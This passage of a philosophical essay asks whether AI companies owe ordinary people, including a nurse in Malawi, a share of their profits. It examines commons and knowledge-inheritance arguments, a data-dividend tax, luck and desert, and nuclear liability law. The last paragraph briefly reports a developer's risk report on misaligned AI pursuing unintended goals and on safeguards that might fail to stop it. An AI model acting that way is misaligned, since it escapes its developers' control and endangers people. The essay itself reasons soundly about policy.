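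If people do own a share, they can collect it without owning part of the company. Simon was commenting on the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs's proposal for a universal basic income. In reply, Van Parijs took up the idea of shared ownership but denied that it meant a basic income could be funded only through dividends on public property.

### Two arguments from the tree of knowledge

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely more on how people produce knowledge than on percentages. Their term "global tree of knowledge" covers both the historical stock of ideas and the present system of researchers, schools, markets and infrastructure that keeps adding to it. They draw a separate argument from each.

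The argument from history treats science as a practice that generations of people have carried on for a common purpose. One of its norms, which the sociologist Robert Merton called communalism, is that those who draw on shared knowledge should add to it. They usually do so by publishing their findings. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think publishing may not be enough for a technology as important as AI, and may even be dangerous if others could use the findings to do harm. A company could instead provide useful services, or spend some of its returns on the health and education of people who will support science in the future. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention research on "lost Einsteins", people who would have become important inventors if they had grown up with the means to do so.

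This is a good argument for giving something back, but it doesn't clearly give the nurse a claim. The debt is to the practice of science, so a company might repay it by endowing universities and publishing new mathematics, which AI systems now produce in large amounts. Spending on health and education would reach more people. But if the purpose is to produce more science, the company should spend the money wherever it finds the most promising children, which may not be in the nurse's town.

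In the argument from present contributions, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh hold that everyone who helps to build a leading AI model, even indirectly, should get something back. Building one takes educated workers, laboratories, online data, power grids, transport and world trade. Miners dig up the minerals, teachers pass on the knowledge, and taxpayers fund much of the rest. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote the philosopher John Broome's principle that stronger claims require more satisfaction than weaker ones, but weaker claims still require some.

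A contributor could therefore complain on her own behalf if she got nothing. However, Broome's principle points towards unequal payments. Someone who has edited Wikipedia for twenty years has presumably done more for AI than the nurse has, and both may have done more than a rich man who has lived off his investments.

### Taking from a commons that nobody can use up

The complaint sounds more serious if AI companies are taking something away. In *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, Williams (2026) compares their use of scientific literature to the enclosure of common land in England, mostly between 1600 and 1800. Villagers had rights to graze animals, grow food and gather firewood on the commons, and lost them when landowners turned the land into private property. Scientific literature is also a commons, which researchers build and share. Until recently nobody could turn all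 of it into private wealth, because there was no practical way to exploit so many small contributions at once, but AI now makes that possible. Williams calls AI companies "defectors", a term for those who take a shared resource for their own gain, and considers $1.5 billion for authors a pittance beside the trillions the companies hope to earn.

Williams also cites a 2025 estimate by Nikhil Kandpal and Colin Raffel that if developers had to pay people to write training data, the data would be the most expensive part of a language model. Williams infers that the data is responsible for most of a model's value and that the companies' own work is incidental by comparison. This inference is too quick, because the estimate measures how much money developers saved rather than the data's share of their profits. As Williams points out, competing companies use much of the same public data, yet some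 earn far more than others.

An obvious objection to the comparison is that using knowledge does not use it up. Villagers could no longer graze their cows on a field once a landowner had fenced it off, but everyone can still read a scientific paper after a company trains a model on it. Paine's ground-rent compensated people for lost land, whereas a company that uses their knowledge does not take it away from them. Williams accepts that, in a limited view, AI leaves the existing commons untouched.

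A defender of the collective claim can reply that contributors are asking for a return on their work rather than compensation for a loss. A songwriter collects royalties even though playing a song doesn't wear it out. But the law gives songwriters an exclusive right partly to encourage them to write songs, and it has never given scientists a similar right over facts or ideas. Most scientists publish because they want other people to use their findings.

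Williams has a better reply, which is that AI damages the system that replenishes the commons. Wikipedia, open-source software and academic journals depend on people who sort good contributions from bad. AI makes it easy to produce plausible rubbish, which these people now have to read. Wikipedia has banned nearly all contributions written with the help of language models, and Williams cites a count of more than ten thousand untrustworthy biomedical articles published in 2025.

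The editors and reviewers have a reasonable complaint about that loss. But it would entitle them to compensation for the damage, whether the AI companies made a large profit or none. Much of the blame also belongs to the people who submit the articles. It is difficult to justify a payment to everyone in the world on this basis.

### Benefits that nobody asked for

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick denied that people owe anything for benefits they never requested. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines that 364 of your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the neighbourhood, each for one day a year. You have sometimes enjoyed listening. Nozick thought you would not have to give up a day to run the system when your turn came, since you never agreed to the arrangement and couldn't avoid hearing the broadcasts.

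Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies, unlike passive listeners, collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and process it to sell the result. A closer comparison would be a neighbour who records every broadcast and makes a fortune from the recordings. He could easily have chosen not to record them, so he can't say that the others forced the benefit on him. Many people would think he ought to share some of the money. That seems fair to me, although it would matter whether the neighbours had told everyone to record whatever they liked.

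Many contributors to online commons have agreed to let others reuse their work. Wikipedia's editors, for example, publish under a licence that allows commercial reuse on certain conditions. But most of them agreed before anyone knew that a company could train a model on the whole encyclopedia, and Williams notes that there is no way to ask everyone who has written on the internet for consent.

Active use also doesn't show that anyone may collect the debt by force. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that Nozick was concerned with enforceable obligations, and that fairness might require a contribution even where compelling it would be wrong. They respond similarly to the objection that engineers were born into a world with a global scientific practice and never chose to join it. They argue that someone who benefits greatly from a cooperative practice can owe it a fair contribution, even if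 the lack of consent leaves doubts about enforcement. Because these arguments don't settle whether the contribution may be enforced, a libertarian could accept them and still oppose a tax.

Nozick's objection is stronger when the benefactors are dead. The Mises Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites a passage in which he argues that what we owe to long-forgotten people does not create a "general floating debt" that present society can collect. Newton might have had a claim against someone who profited from his mechanics, but a nurse living today contributed no more to that work than the person who profited. Alperovitz and Daly call inherited knowledge an unearned gift. If it is a gift to everyone, the people who received it don't obviously owe one another anything for using it.

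Sternberg (2010), in *The Knowledge Inheritance Theory Of Distributive Justice*, denies that their case justifies redistribution. The case does have a gap. If a billionaire doesn't deserve the part of his income that comes from inherited knowledge, because he did nothing to create that knowledge, then other people don't deserve it for the same reason. To conclude that everyone should have an equal share, one has to add that people should divide unearned gains equally. That principle may well be true, but it is about equality and would apply just as much to gains unrelated to knowledge.

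This problem does not arise for living contributors. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that many people and institutions, often with public money, keep old knowledge accessible and teach it to the next generation. Those people can ask for a return on work they did themselves.

### Who profits from knowledge that is free to all

An AI company's competitors have access to the same inherited knowledge, so that knowledge can't by itself explain why one company succeeded and another failed. Supporters of the collective claim sometimes argue from this shared access that when several people are close to the same discovery, the world would soon have had it without the winner. Dollars & Sense's *Unjust Deserts by Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly* (2009) describes two such cases: Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus in the 1670s, and Darwin hurried into print after Wallace sent him a manuscript. This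 argument weakens the winner's claim to deserve the whole prize, but it doesn't show that the rest of humanity has earned it.

The objection also applies to profits. Suppose an AI service is worth $100 to a customer and costs $10 to provide. If many companies can use the same knowledge and equipment, competition will push the price down towards $10, and the customer will keep most of the $90 difference. If only one company can provide it, that company might charge $90 and make $80. Inherited knowledge contributes equally in both cases, so the company's $80 profit comes from whatever keeps competitors out, such as secret methods, scarce chips or a long head start.

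The example also supports a reply to an AI company that concludes it owes nothing for knowledge because its profit is a return on the scarce things it owns. Without the obstacle to competition, most of the value that free knowledge made possible would have gone to the public as lower prices. A company that can keep competitors out captures that value. The collective claim is therefore most plausible against profits that come from a lack of competition, and much weaker against a company that earns an ordinary return while cutting its prices. The claim supports a charge on the company's economic rent, not on all its sales.

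It remains unclear how much of the rent the public should get. The engineers who found the secret method created some of that rent, and they may have needed the hope of a large reward to try.

### What companies already pay

AI companies pay their staff and suppliers, pay taxes, and sell products that may be worth much more to customers than they cost. An engineer's former teacher received a salary, and someone who has been paid for their work normally has no further claim on the buyer's profits. This is a good answer to many contributors who might claim a share of the profits. A miner who earns too little has a complaint about unfair wages, but those wages would be just as unfair if the AI company made no profit.

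Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that existing payments reach people widely or fairly. Their point is most persuasive for people who were never paid, such as volunteers who answered questions on forums or wrote free software, and for people outside the countries where the companies pay tax. If the imaginary company with $2.34 trillion in after-tax profits paid all its tax in the United States at the federal rate of 21%, it would owe about $620 billion. That is roughly $1,800 for each American, while a country such as Malawi would receive none of it.

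Cheap products reach people in other countries more easily. If the nurse uses a free chatbot to check a dosage or learn a new procedure, it might be worth more to her over several years than a small cash payment. Free products can reduce what a company owes, but only to people who can use them. Two billion people have no internet access, according to a figure Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite, and many of them live in countries like hers.

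### People who did not contribute

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh consider people who have made no identifiable contribution to AI, such as young children, farmers, fishers and the inhabitants of remote islands. They reply that nobody can trace contributions in such detail, but contributions are certainly widespread, so the best practical course is to make sure everyone benefits. Their argument for including children is that the practice of science needs to be kept going. They also note that common ownership of natural resources, if people accept it, would include everyone without requiring them to show a contribution.

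The practical reply is reasonable. A worldwide investigation into who helped train AI would be extremely expensive, and it would probably reward people with good records and good lawyers, as the registration rule did in the authors' settlement. But the reply justifies paying non-contributors only because sorting them out is too difficult. A child in a fishing village would get the money without being entitled to it as a contributor. If companies could trace contributions cheaply, this reason for including her would disappear.

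This argument also supports equal payments only as a convenience. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that people may disagree about how much is due and whether everyone should get the same amount.

### A tax on capabilities that a company can't account for

Proposals for a data dividend, a payment to the public for the data that companies use, are older than today's AI models. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was considering one, the computer scientist Nick Vincent and colleagues examined how to fund and distribute it. In a 2021 report, they suggested taxing companies according to how much they depend on data, using the number of users as a rough measure, and spending the revenue on public goods. They advised against trying to calculate what each person's data was worth.

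In *AI Dividends Without Taxing Compute, Automation, or Equity*, Vincent (2026) proposes a new version for companies that profit from AI. Vincent starts from what a language model can do, because the number of users is a poor measure of how much the model depends on public text. Because all current methods for building powerful AI depend on large amounts of data, the tax authority would presume that a very capable and profitable system draws heavily on the commons. It would then treat part of the company's rent as coming from the commons, and Vincent suggests 50% as a placeholder for that share.

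The company could then reduce its bill by showing where the model's abilities came from. It would have to document its data, prove that it acquired the data fairly (for example, under a licence), and show that the data plausibly produced those abilities. Vincent calls data that meets these requirements "explained data". Independent auditors would check the evidence, the tax authority would set the rules, and courts or tribunals would settle disputes. A more capable model would need more explained data to get the same reduction.

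In Vincent's example, a system earns $10 billion a year in rent, so the presumed commons share is $5 billion. If the company can explain half of the data that matters, the taxable amount falls to $2.5 billion. Vincent doesn't set a tax rate, so the table uses 40% to show what the company might pay.

| Share of relevant data explained | Taxable amount | Tax at 40% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $5 billion | $2 billion |
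| 50% | $2.5 billion | $1 billion |
| 90% | $500 million | $200 million |
| 100% | $0 | $0 |

The company saves $1 billion a year by explaining half its data, so it would be willing to pay up to that much for licences. At $3,000 a book, close to what Anthropic is paying, it could license about 333,000 books a year. Authors would gain bargaining power even if no court required a company to pay for training. If the company with $2.34 trillion in profits explained none of its data, and all of those profits were rent, the tax would be $468 billion, or about $57 for each person in the world.

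The main advantage of the presumption is that it puts the burden of proof on the company, which can find out what its model was trained on, while the public can't. But even the company may find it hard to tell which data produced which ability. One method is to train a version of the model without a certain body of text and see how much worse it performs. If two encyclopedias cover the same facts, though, removing either one may make almost no difference. A company that had licensed one and copied the other without paying could then argue that the copied one contributed nothing. Auditors would need a rule for such cases, and companies would have billions of dollars at stake in it.

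Better algorithms cause a similar problem. If a company doubles its model's abilities through a new training method, its presumed debt to the commons rises even though it has taken nothing more from the commons. Vincent describes the tax as falling only on unexplained capability, but an explanation in terms of data won't help a company whose improvement came from something else. The 50% share is roughly a fixed deduction for computing power and research, and such a deduction can only be right on average.

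Vincent would ideally put the revenue into a single global fund, because people around the world created the data, but considers national or regional funds more realistic, with agreements to share some of the money more widely. Each dollar a company spends on licences goes to a data owner, often a publisher, and reduces the tax that might have reached the nurse. If the tax worked perfectly as an incentive to license, companies would license all their data and the fund would be nearly empty.

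Some writers and volunteers would then have been paid, but the debt for inherited knowledge, if there is one, would remain. A company that licenses a physics textbook pays the author and publisher for their explanation of the physics. The publisher paid nothing for the physics itself, which took centuries of work by people who are mostly dead.

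## AI fortunes, luck and desert

Every AI company could draw on the same inherited knowledge, yet by November 2026 Anthropic's seven founders were worth about $20 billion each. The company first sold shares to the public at $83, and the day after trading began they cost about $85, valuing the company at around $1.1 trillion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*. Desert here means what a person merits because of effort, skill or contribution. The founders are no doubt talented and hard-working, but so are many people on ordinary salaries, perhaps including the nurse in Malawi. If luck explains most of the difference in wealth, the founders may not deserve all of it.

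### Who gained from Anthropic's shares

Anthropic's founders together own about $142 billion of the company, less than half of the $316 billion that Amazon and Google own. Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (2026) reports that the staff's options and other share awards were worth nearly $250 billion at the offering price. That averages about $45 million for each of some 5,300 employees, though former employees own part of it and the distribution is very uneven. Cameron cites an estimate that 600 early employees have more than $100 million each.

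Outside investors did well too. Sound Ventures, a fund that the actor Ashton Kutcher co-founded, put in $435 million and now has about $7 billion. The investment firm Iconiq has invested more than $6 billion since 2025, and its stake is worth more than $26 billion.

These fortunes are mostly on paper. Anthropic's shares fell from about $97 to $85 between Thursday's close and Friday afternoon, along with other technology shares, and each founder lost nearly $3 billion. What any of them deserved is unlikely to have changed in that time.

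OpenAI has put off its own public offering until the first half of 2027. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), it is trying to raise up to $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, after investors showed too little interest in its September plan to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more. Investors therefore value the two companies about equally, which suggests they don't yet expect either one to take the whole market.

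### The method that Google published

In 2017 eight researchers at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which described a neural network design called the transformer. Most earlier language networks processed text one word at a time. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with each other at once, which let developers split the work across many chips and train much larger models on much more text. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the transformer a year later, and today's leading chatbots use designs derived from it.

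If rewards followed contribution, the eight researchers who introduced the transformer would be among the richest people in AI, and Google would collect a fee from every competitor. Google owns a large part of Anthropic, but it got that stake by investing money, as Amazon did, not by publishing the transformer. The eight also built on the work of a different team, which had used attention, the mechanism for comparing words, in a translation system in 2014. Somebody else would probably have found a similar design before long.

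The largest fortunes went to people who owned shares in the right company at the right time. Some of them also made important discoveries, but many other people who did have no such fortune.

### Luck egalitarianism

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that nobody deserves to have been born with more talent than others, or into a family that helped them develop it. He thought that even a person's willingness to make an effort depends partly on their upbringing. The value of a talent also depends on when its owner lives. Someone born in 1930 with a gift for training neural networks would have reached retirement age before computers were powerful enough for them to make much use of it.

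Rawls thought the distribution of talents was neither just nor unjust in itself, and that talented people may earn more than others if this also benefits the worst off.

This leaves little room for the choices people make. If two people start with the same money and talents, and one works while the other surfs, it isn't obvious that the worker owes the surfer anything. In 1981, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin tried to take such choices into account by distinguishing two kinds of luck. Option luck is the result of a gamble that a person took but could have declined. Brute luck is all other luck. Buying a share that rises is good option luck, while being hit by a meteorite is bad brute luck. Insurance connects the two, because a person who could have insured against a disaster and chose not to has in effect gambled on avoiding it.

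Dworkin thought that people who start with equal resources may keep what they win from gambles, but that a just society compensates people for bad brute luck, including a lack of marketable talent. In 1989, G. A. Cohen agreed that choice matters but argued that Dworkin's focus on resources was too narrow. He thought egalitarians should object to any disadvantage for which a person can't be held responsible. For example, someone whose arms work normally but hurt badly after every movement may have as many resources as anyone, but still has a claim to painkillers.

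The central idea of these views, known as luck egalitarianism, is that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through no choice or fault of their own. This helps the nurse because she doesn't need to have contributed to AI or signed anything. She only has to be worse off through bad luck, and where she was born might be enough.

### Two labs three months apart

Suppose two labs employ equally skilled people who work equally hard. One lab's shipment of chips arrives on time, while the other's is held up in a port. The first lab launches a transformative AI system three months before its rival can. Customers build their businesses around it, the revenue pays for more chips, and the rival never catches up. The first lab makes nearly all of the technology's $1 trillion annual profit.

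Suppose two AI labs compete in a winner-take-all market, where a competitor's reward depends on its rank and a small difference in performance can produce a huge difference in income. Without the winner, the other lab would have launched an equally good system three months later. By this comparison, the winner's contribution is to make such a system available about three months earlier.

Suppose the system creates $4 trillion of value a year after costs, of which customers get $3 trillion and the winning lab gets $1 trillion. Supplying it three months earlier is worth $1 trillion, once. The lab collects that much every year, so over ten years it receives $10 trillion for a contribution worth $1 trillion.

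The winner can fairly object that the two labs' contributions should add up to more than $1 trillion. By the same test, the second lab contributed nothing, since the world would have had the system without it. But if neither lab had existed, and nobody else had built the system, the world would have lost $40 trillion over ten years.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, solves this by averaging what each party adds over every possible order of arrival. The first lab adds the full $40 trillion if it arrives before the second, but only the extra three months, worth $1 trillion, if it arrives after. Its average is $20.5 trillion. The second lab adds $39 trillion if it arrives before the first and nothing if it arrives after, so its average is $19.5 trillion.

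On this measure the winner could even claim to be underpaid, although the calculation gives the two labs all the credit and none to the chip makers and earlier researchers, who were also necessary. But the labs contributed almost equally, yet one gets $10 trillion and the other gets nothing. So whether the winner's profit is too large depends on how one measures contribution, but neither measure justifies the gap between the labs.

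### How much a little luck can matter

Some AI labs are better than others, but the best one may not win, even if skill matters far more than luck. Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell University, simulated this kind of contest in *Success and Luck* (2016). Each contestant got random scores for skill and luck. Skill counted for 98% of the total and luck for 2%, and the highest total won. According to InvestmentNews' *Here's how much luck really plays a part in your wealth*, the most skilled contestant won only 22% of the time when there were 1,000 contestants, and 6% when there were 100,000.

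Suppose a contest weights skill at 98 percent and luck at 2 percent. A contestant who scores 99.9 out of 100 for skill and 20 for luck gets 97.9 plus 0.4, or 98.3. Another who scores 99 for skill and 90 for luck gets 97 plus 1.8, or 98.8, and wins. A large field has many people with nearly perfect skill, and at least one of them will probably also be very lucky. Frank told The Hustle that the differences in skill at the top of any profession are almost imperceptible.

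The winners in such a contest are still very good. Significance, a statistics magazine, published a similar simulation in which PhD students competed for 450 jobs as professors and luck counted for 5%. The successful candidates had an average merit score of 92, compared with 75 for all the students. Merit alone would have been enough for 330 of them, but the other 120 needed luck. Luck had less effect here than in Frank's contests, presumably because there were 450 prizes instead of one.

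Frank assumed the 2% figure, so his simulation shows what follows if luck matters a little, not how much it matters in the AI industry. It also applies better to people than to companies. Only a handful of labs are competing to build the best model, and with so few contestants, a difference in skill is more likely to decide the result. But thousands of capable researchers could have ended up with a founder's shares in Anthropic, and it would be surprising if the seven who did were the seven most deserving.

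Lucky people may still have contributed to their own success. The American Interest's *Success and Luck* (2017), a critical review of Frank's book, describes how the writer Michael Lewis got a job at the investment bank Salomon Brothers after sitting next to the wife of one of its employees, and later wrote the bestseller *Liar's Poker*. The reviewer asks whether she would have insisted on the job for any other young man, and whether another young man would have given up the salary to write a book. Lewis needed the luck, but he also did something unusual with it. The same is surely true of the people who left secure jobs in 2021 to start Anthropic.

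### The case for letting winners keep the money

Frank's contests leave out the customers, who are central to the best-known recent defence of large fortunes. Mankiw (2013), in *Defending the One Percent*, imagines a society in which everyone has the same income. An entrepreneur then invents a product that everyone wants, and each person buys it for $100. Each buyer is better off, or they wouldn't have bought it, and the entrepreneur is now far richer than everyone else. Nobody has an obvious complaint about any of the sales, so it is hard to see how the resulting fortune could be unjust.

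Mankiw proposes that people should be paid in line with their contributions. In a competitive market without side effects on others, workers earn their marginal product, the amount by which output would fall if they left. In his view, taxes should pay for public goods and correct harms such as pollution, but a government that took 75% of a high income would be acting wrongly even if nobody worked less as a result. He also disputes the suspicion that top executives are paid so much only because weak boards allow it, pointing out that companies with a controlling owner, who has every reason to save money, also pay their chief executives very well.

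Robert Nozick responded to the claim that nobody deserves their talents by arguing that people can still be entitled to what they earn with them. He reasoned that if every basis for desert had to be deserved in turn, nobody could deserve anything. Most people take the same view of their bodies. They accept that the government may not take one of a person's two healthy kidneys for somebody born with none, even though nobody has earned their kidneys.

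Investors can also argue that they took a risk. In March 2025, they valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, about an eighteenth of the $1.1 trillion it was worth after the listing. If they thought it had a 1 in 18 chance of reaching that value and would otherwise be worthless, the price was about fair, ignoring interest and the shares it issued later. If Anthropic had failed, they would have borne the loss without compensation. Their gain is therefore option luck, and on Dworkin's view people who gamble from a fair starting point may keep what they win.

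Finally, large rewards encourage people to try things that usually fail. If AI can cure diseases, the cures may come sooner if founders can make $20 billion each than if they can make only a good salary. The nurse's patients would benefit, so she has a reason to want the rewards to be large.

### Whether the contribution matches the pay

Robert Solow, in a reply to Mankiw excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read*, objected that Mankiw tacitly treats the richest 1% as mainly innovators whose products benefit everyone. Solow wrote that there would be less alarm if that were so. His objection is weaker for AI, since the founders of Anthropic and OpenAI built something that many millions of people choose to use.

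*Just Deserts*, another response, disputes the economic theory behind the defence, arguing that pay depends on bargaining power as well as productivity. An AI researcher's pay rises when a rival company tries to hire her, even if her work stays the same.

But the example of the two labs is a more direct challenge, because it accepts Mankiw's own standard. If pay should match marginal product, the winner should get a one-time payment of about $1 trillion, since without it the world would have lost only three months of supply. Mankiw concedes that the case for higher taxes on top earners would be strong if they earned much more than they contributed, but he denies that they do. He may be right about the American economy in 2013, but he would be wrong about an industry in which the first company to finish takes nearly everything.

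By this standard, a company deserves more if it wins because its system is far better than any rival's. If the next lab were ten years behind, the winner's marginal contribution would be ten years of supply, worth $40 trillion in the example, and its $10 trillion profit would look modest. How much a company deserves therefore depends on how close its competitors are, which outsiders can at least estimate.

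### Gambles that few people could take

Dworkin lets people keep their winnings only if they started with equal resources and had the same gambles open to them. The people who made money on Anthropic before the listing did not start out equal with everyone else. American rules mostly restrict sales of shares in private companies to institutions and wealthy individuals, and the nurse would have had no money to spare even if she had been allowed to buy. She didn't choose to play safe by not investing. By the time ordinary people could buy the shares on a stock exchange, most of the growth had already happened.

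The gamble was also rather one-sided for the staff. They held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91. If the shares had become worthless, they would have let the options lapse and kept the salaries they had already earned. Some of them took a real risk by giving up better pay elsewhere, but that risk was small compared with $45 million.

An investor who started with an unfair advantage can still deserve part of the gain, because they risked their money and someone had to take that risk. But the unfair start means the gain mixes option luck with brute luck, so the investor can't defend all of it as the result of a choice.

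Dworkin proposed a way to separate luck from desert. He asked what insurance people would buy if they had equal wealth and didn't yet know how much their talents would earn. Suppose everyone had a one in a million chance of becoming an AI founder with $20 billion. That chance is worth $20,000 on average, but most people would swap it for $10,000 in cash. So they would agree in advance to a tax that took most of the fortune from the few winners and paid a modest sum to everyone else.

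Mankiw objects that the same reasoning would justify compulsory kidney donation, because people who didn't know whether they would get kidney disease would also want that insurance. If a person's right to her kidneys can override an imaginary insurance contract, perhaps her right to her earnings can too. The comparison has some force against taxes on ordinary wages, but less against taxes on shares, which exist only because of company law and which nobody needs to stay alive.

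### Sharing rent without reducing effort

If a founder would have done the same work for $1 billion and received $20 billion, the other $19 billion is economic rent, since nobody had to pay it to get the work done. An 80% tax on that rent would leave her with $4.8 billion, and she would still have a good reason to start the company. All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company, though someone who wants to choose where the money goes might object to a tax that took as much.

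Rent looks larger after a gamble has succeeded than before. Suppose investors put $1 billion into each of ten AI companies. Nine fail and one returns $15 billion. The successful investment appears to have earned $14 billion of nearly pure rent, but the ten together earned only $5 billion. If the government took half of the $14 billion and ignored the failures, investors would get back $8 billion of the $10 billion they had spent, and they wouldn't make such investments again.

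A government can share profits without discouraging investment if it shares the losses too. In 1948 the economist E. Cary Brown analysed a tax under which the state refunds part of every investment and takes the same share of every return. At 50%, the investors in the example and the state each pay $5 billion and receive $7.5 billion. The investors still gain 50% on their own money, so they have the same reason to invest as before. This works less neatly for effort, because a tax authority can't refund half of a founder's work.

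The incentive argument also assumes that more effort to win is always useful. In the two-lab example, launching three months earlier gives the world a one-time benefit of $1 trillion, but it is worth $1 trillion a year to a lab, or about $10 trillion today if the lab discounts future profits at 10%. Both labs therefore have reason to spend far more on speed than it is worth to the world, and to spend less time on safety testing. A smaller prize would reduce this waste, and in the racing model of Bova and colleagues, sharing the prize also made disaster less likely.

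Even where a large reward is necessary, the person who receives it doesn't automatically deserve it. Cohen compared the argument for incentives to a kidnapper's argument that children should be with their parents, that they won't be unless the parents pay, and that the parents should therefore pay. The conclusion may be sound advice, but the kidnapper himself makes the second premise true. Unlike the kidnapper, a founder who refuses to do valuable work for less than $20 billion commits no crime and is free to turn the work down, but her refusal doesn't make the money justly hers.

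### Elizabeth Anderson's objection

Some egalitarians reject the idea of correcting for luck. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that luck egalitarians are too harsh to people who choose badly and insulting to people who are merely unlucky. An uninsured reckless driver chose to take the risk, so a strict luck egalitarian has no reason to send an ambulance. To compensate people for a lack of talent, the state would have to decide who lacks it. Anderson imagined the letters the state would send with the cheques, explaining to people that they were being paid because their abilities are worth little to others.

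Luck egalitarians can reply that they also accept other moral principles, which would rule out leaving anyone to bleed to death at the roadside. A scheme for sharing AI profits could also avoid the humiliating letters by taxing the winners' economic rent and paying the money out according to income, without assessing anyone's talents.

Anderson's more basic point, which is harder to answer, was that equality is about how people treat each other. She thought its aim is a society in which nobody dominates or looks down on anyone else. People need enough money, education and health care to take part as equals, but above that level it doesn't matter that some got richer by luck. On this view, a $20 billion fortune isn't wrong in itself. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of shareholder votes while owning a minority of the shares, and Anderson's followers would probably worry more about that than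 about the money.

This would limit the nurse's claim to what she needs to live as an equal. Anderson also wrote mainly about the citizens of a democracy, so applying her view here requires a further argument that an American company and a nurse in Malawi have a relationship that could be equal or unequal.

### From an undeserved gain to somebody else's claim

Suppose the winning lab doesn't deserve most of its $1 trillion a year. If desert decides who should get that money instead, the lab that finished three months later has the strongest claim, because its staff were as skilled and worked as hard. By the same standard, a nurse who played no part in developing AI deserves none of it.

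As with inherited knowledge, her claim needs the further principle that people should share undeserved gains, either equally or by helping those with the worst luck. Cohen would have accepted this principle, but Nozick would have rejected it because he thought that goods come into the world already attached to the people who made them. In his view, only something like manna from heaven would be free for anyone to divide. The case for the nurse depends on the principle at least as much as on the evidence about luck, and Frank's simulation can't support the principle.

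The same principle would give her a complaint against lucky oil heirs and property owners, and perhaps against most people in rich countries. AI profits might be a convenient source of money because so much of them would be economic rent, but an AI company could reasonably ask why it should pay before the others. The principle also would not naturally lead to equal shares. A profit of $1 trillion is about $122 for each person in the world, or $1,000 for each of the poorest billion. A luck egalitarian would usually prefer to give it to the poorest billion, who might not include a nurse with a steady salary.

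Even if a fortune comes from luck, that doesn't settle who may collect it. Someone who finds a $100 note in the street has done nothing to deserve it, but a passer-by has no right to take it from her, even to give to a poorer person. A government with authority over her could tax it. The United States has that authority over Anthropic and its shareholders, but Malawi doesn't, and it doesn't gain any just because their fortunes came from luck.

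## Nuclear liability law and compensation for imposed risk

An AI company might owe the nurse in Malawi something for putting her life in danger, even if it owes her nothing for her bad luck. If transformative AI could kill people on a very large scale, she faces that danger whether or not she uses it, and nobody has asked her permission. None of Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's five arguments rests on imposed risk, although such risk affects everyone and links her directly to the company. Other industries also expose strangers to the risk of rare disasters, and American law has addressed this risk for nuclear power since 1957.

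### How the Price-Anderson Act works

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act so that victims of a reactor accident could get compensation, and to encourage private companies to build reactors by capping what they might have to pay. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes three layers of money:

- The owner of each reactor site must buy $500 million of private liability insurance.
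- If the damage exceeds that, operators all over the country share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the pool, this layer holds about $15 billion.
- If a court finds that even this may not be enough, operators pay up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor.

The total is about $16.3 billion. Congress has committed to considering further relief if the money runs out, but not to any amount. It has extended the Act until the end of 2065.

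Operators pay into the shared pool only after an accident. The Congressional Research Service (2025) calls these payments "retrospective premiums" and says every large reactor owes the same amount. A careful operator could therefore owe $158 million per reactor because of a careless operator elsewhere, which gives it a reason to care how others run their plants. The industry funds the pool entirely, according to American Nuclear Insurers, which administers it. The system is cheap in ordinary years, and the average site paid a premium of about $1.5 million in 2025.

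The best-known test was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated, replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families, and later settled a class action over economic losses. They paid about $71 million, roughly half of the private insurance then available. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. No American accident has required money from the shared pool.

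### Who pays above the cap

A worse accident could easily exhaust the pool. In 2016 Japan's government estimated compensation for the Fukushima disaster at about ¥7.9 trillion, then roughly $70 billion. The American pool would cover less than a quarter of that. The law protects reactor owners from damage awards above the limit (Congressional Research Service, 2018), so victims would depend on Congress for the rest.

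Critics object that the Price-Anderson Act's cap on liability leaves the public carrying the largest risks, and that a company that will never pay for the worst accidents has too little reason to prevent them. A federal court agreed in 1977 and struck down the cap, which was then $560 million. The Supreme Court reversed a year later in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*. It reasoned that the Act gave victims a guaranteed fund, did not require them to prove fault after a serious accident, and included Congress's promise to take action, whereas without the Act they might have had to sue a bankrupt electricity company.

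The Court was right that unlimited liability means little once a company runs out of money, but this doesn't answer the complaint about who gains. In years without an accident, reactor owners keep the profits while the public bears the risk of the largest losses, a risk an insurer would charge a premium to take on.

AI developers are in a similar position, except that the possible losses are much larger. A pool of five developers on the nuclear terms, at $158 million each, would hold $790 million. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI paid out their entire market value of about $2.35 trillion, each person in the world would receive only about $290. After the worst possible disaster, nobody would be left to award or receive compensation.

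### Evidence that the danger is real

Reactors have melted down, but no AI system has caused a catastrophe, so the nurse needs evidence that she is in danger, and some of it comes from the developers. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that the expected harm from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, is low. The argument depends heavily on severe hidden misalignment being very unlikely, because Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned throughout. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, the company had rated this risk "very low" in its previous report.

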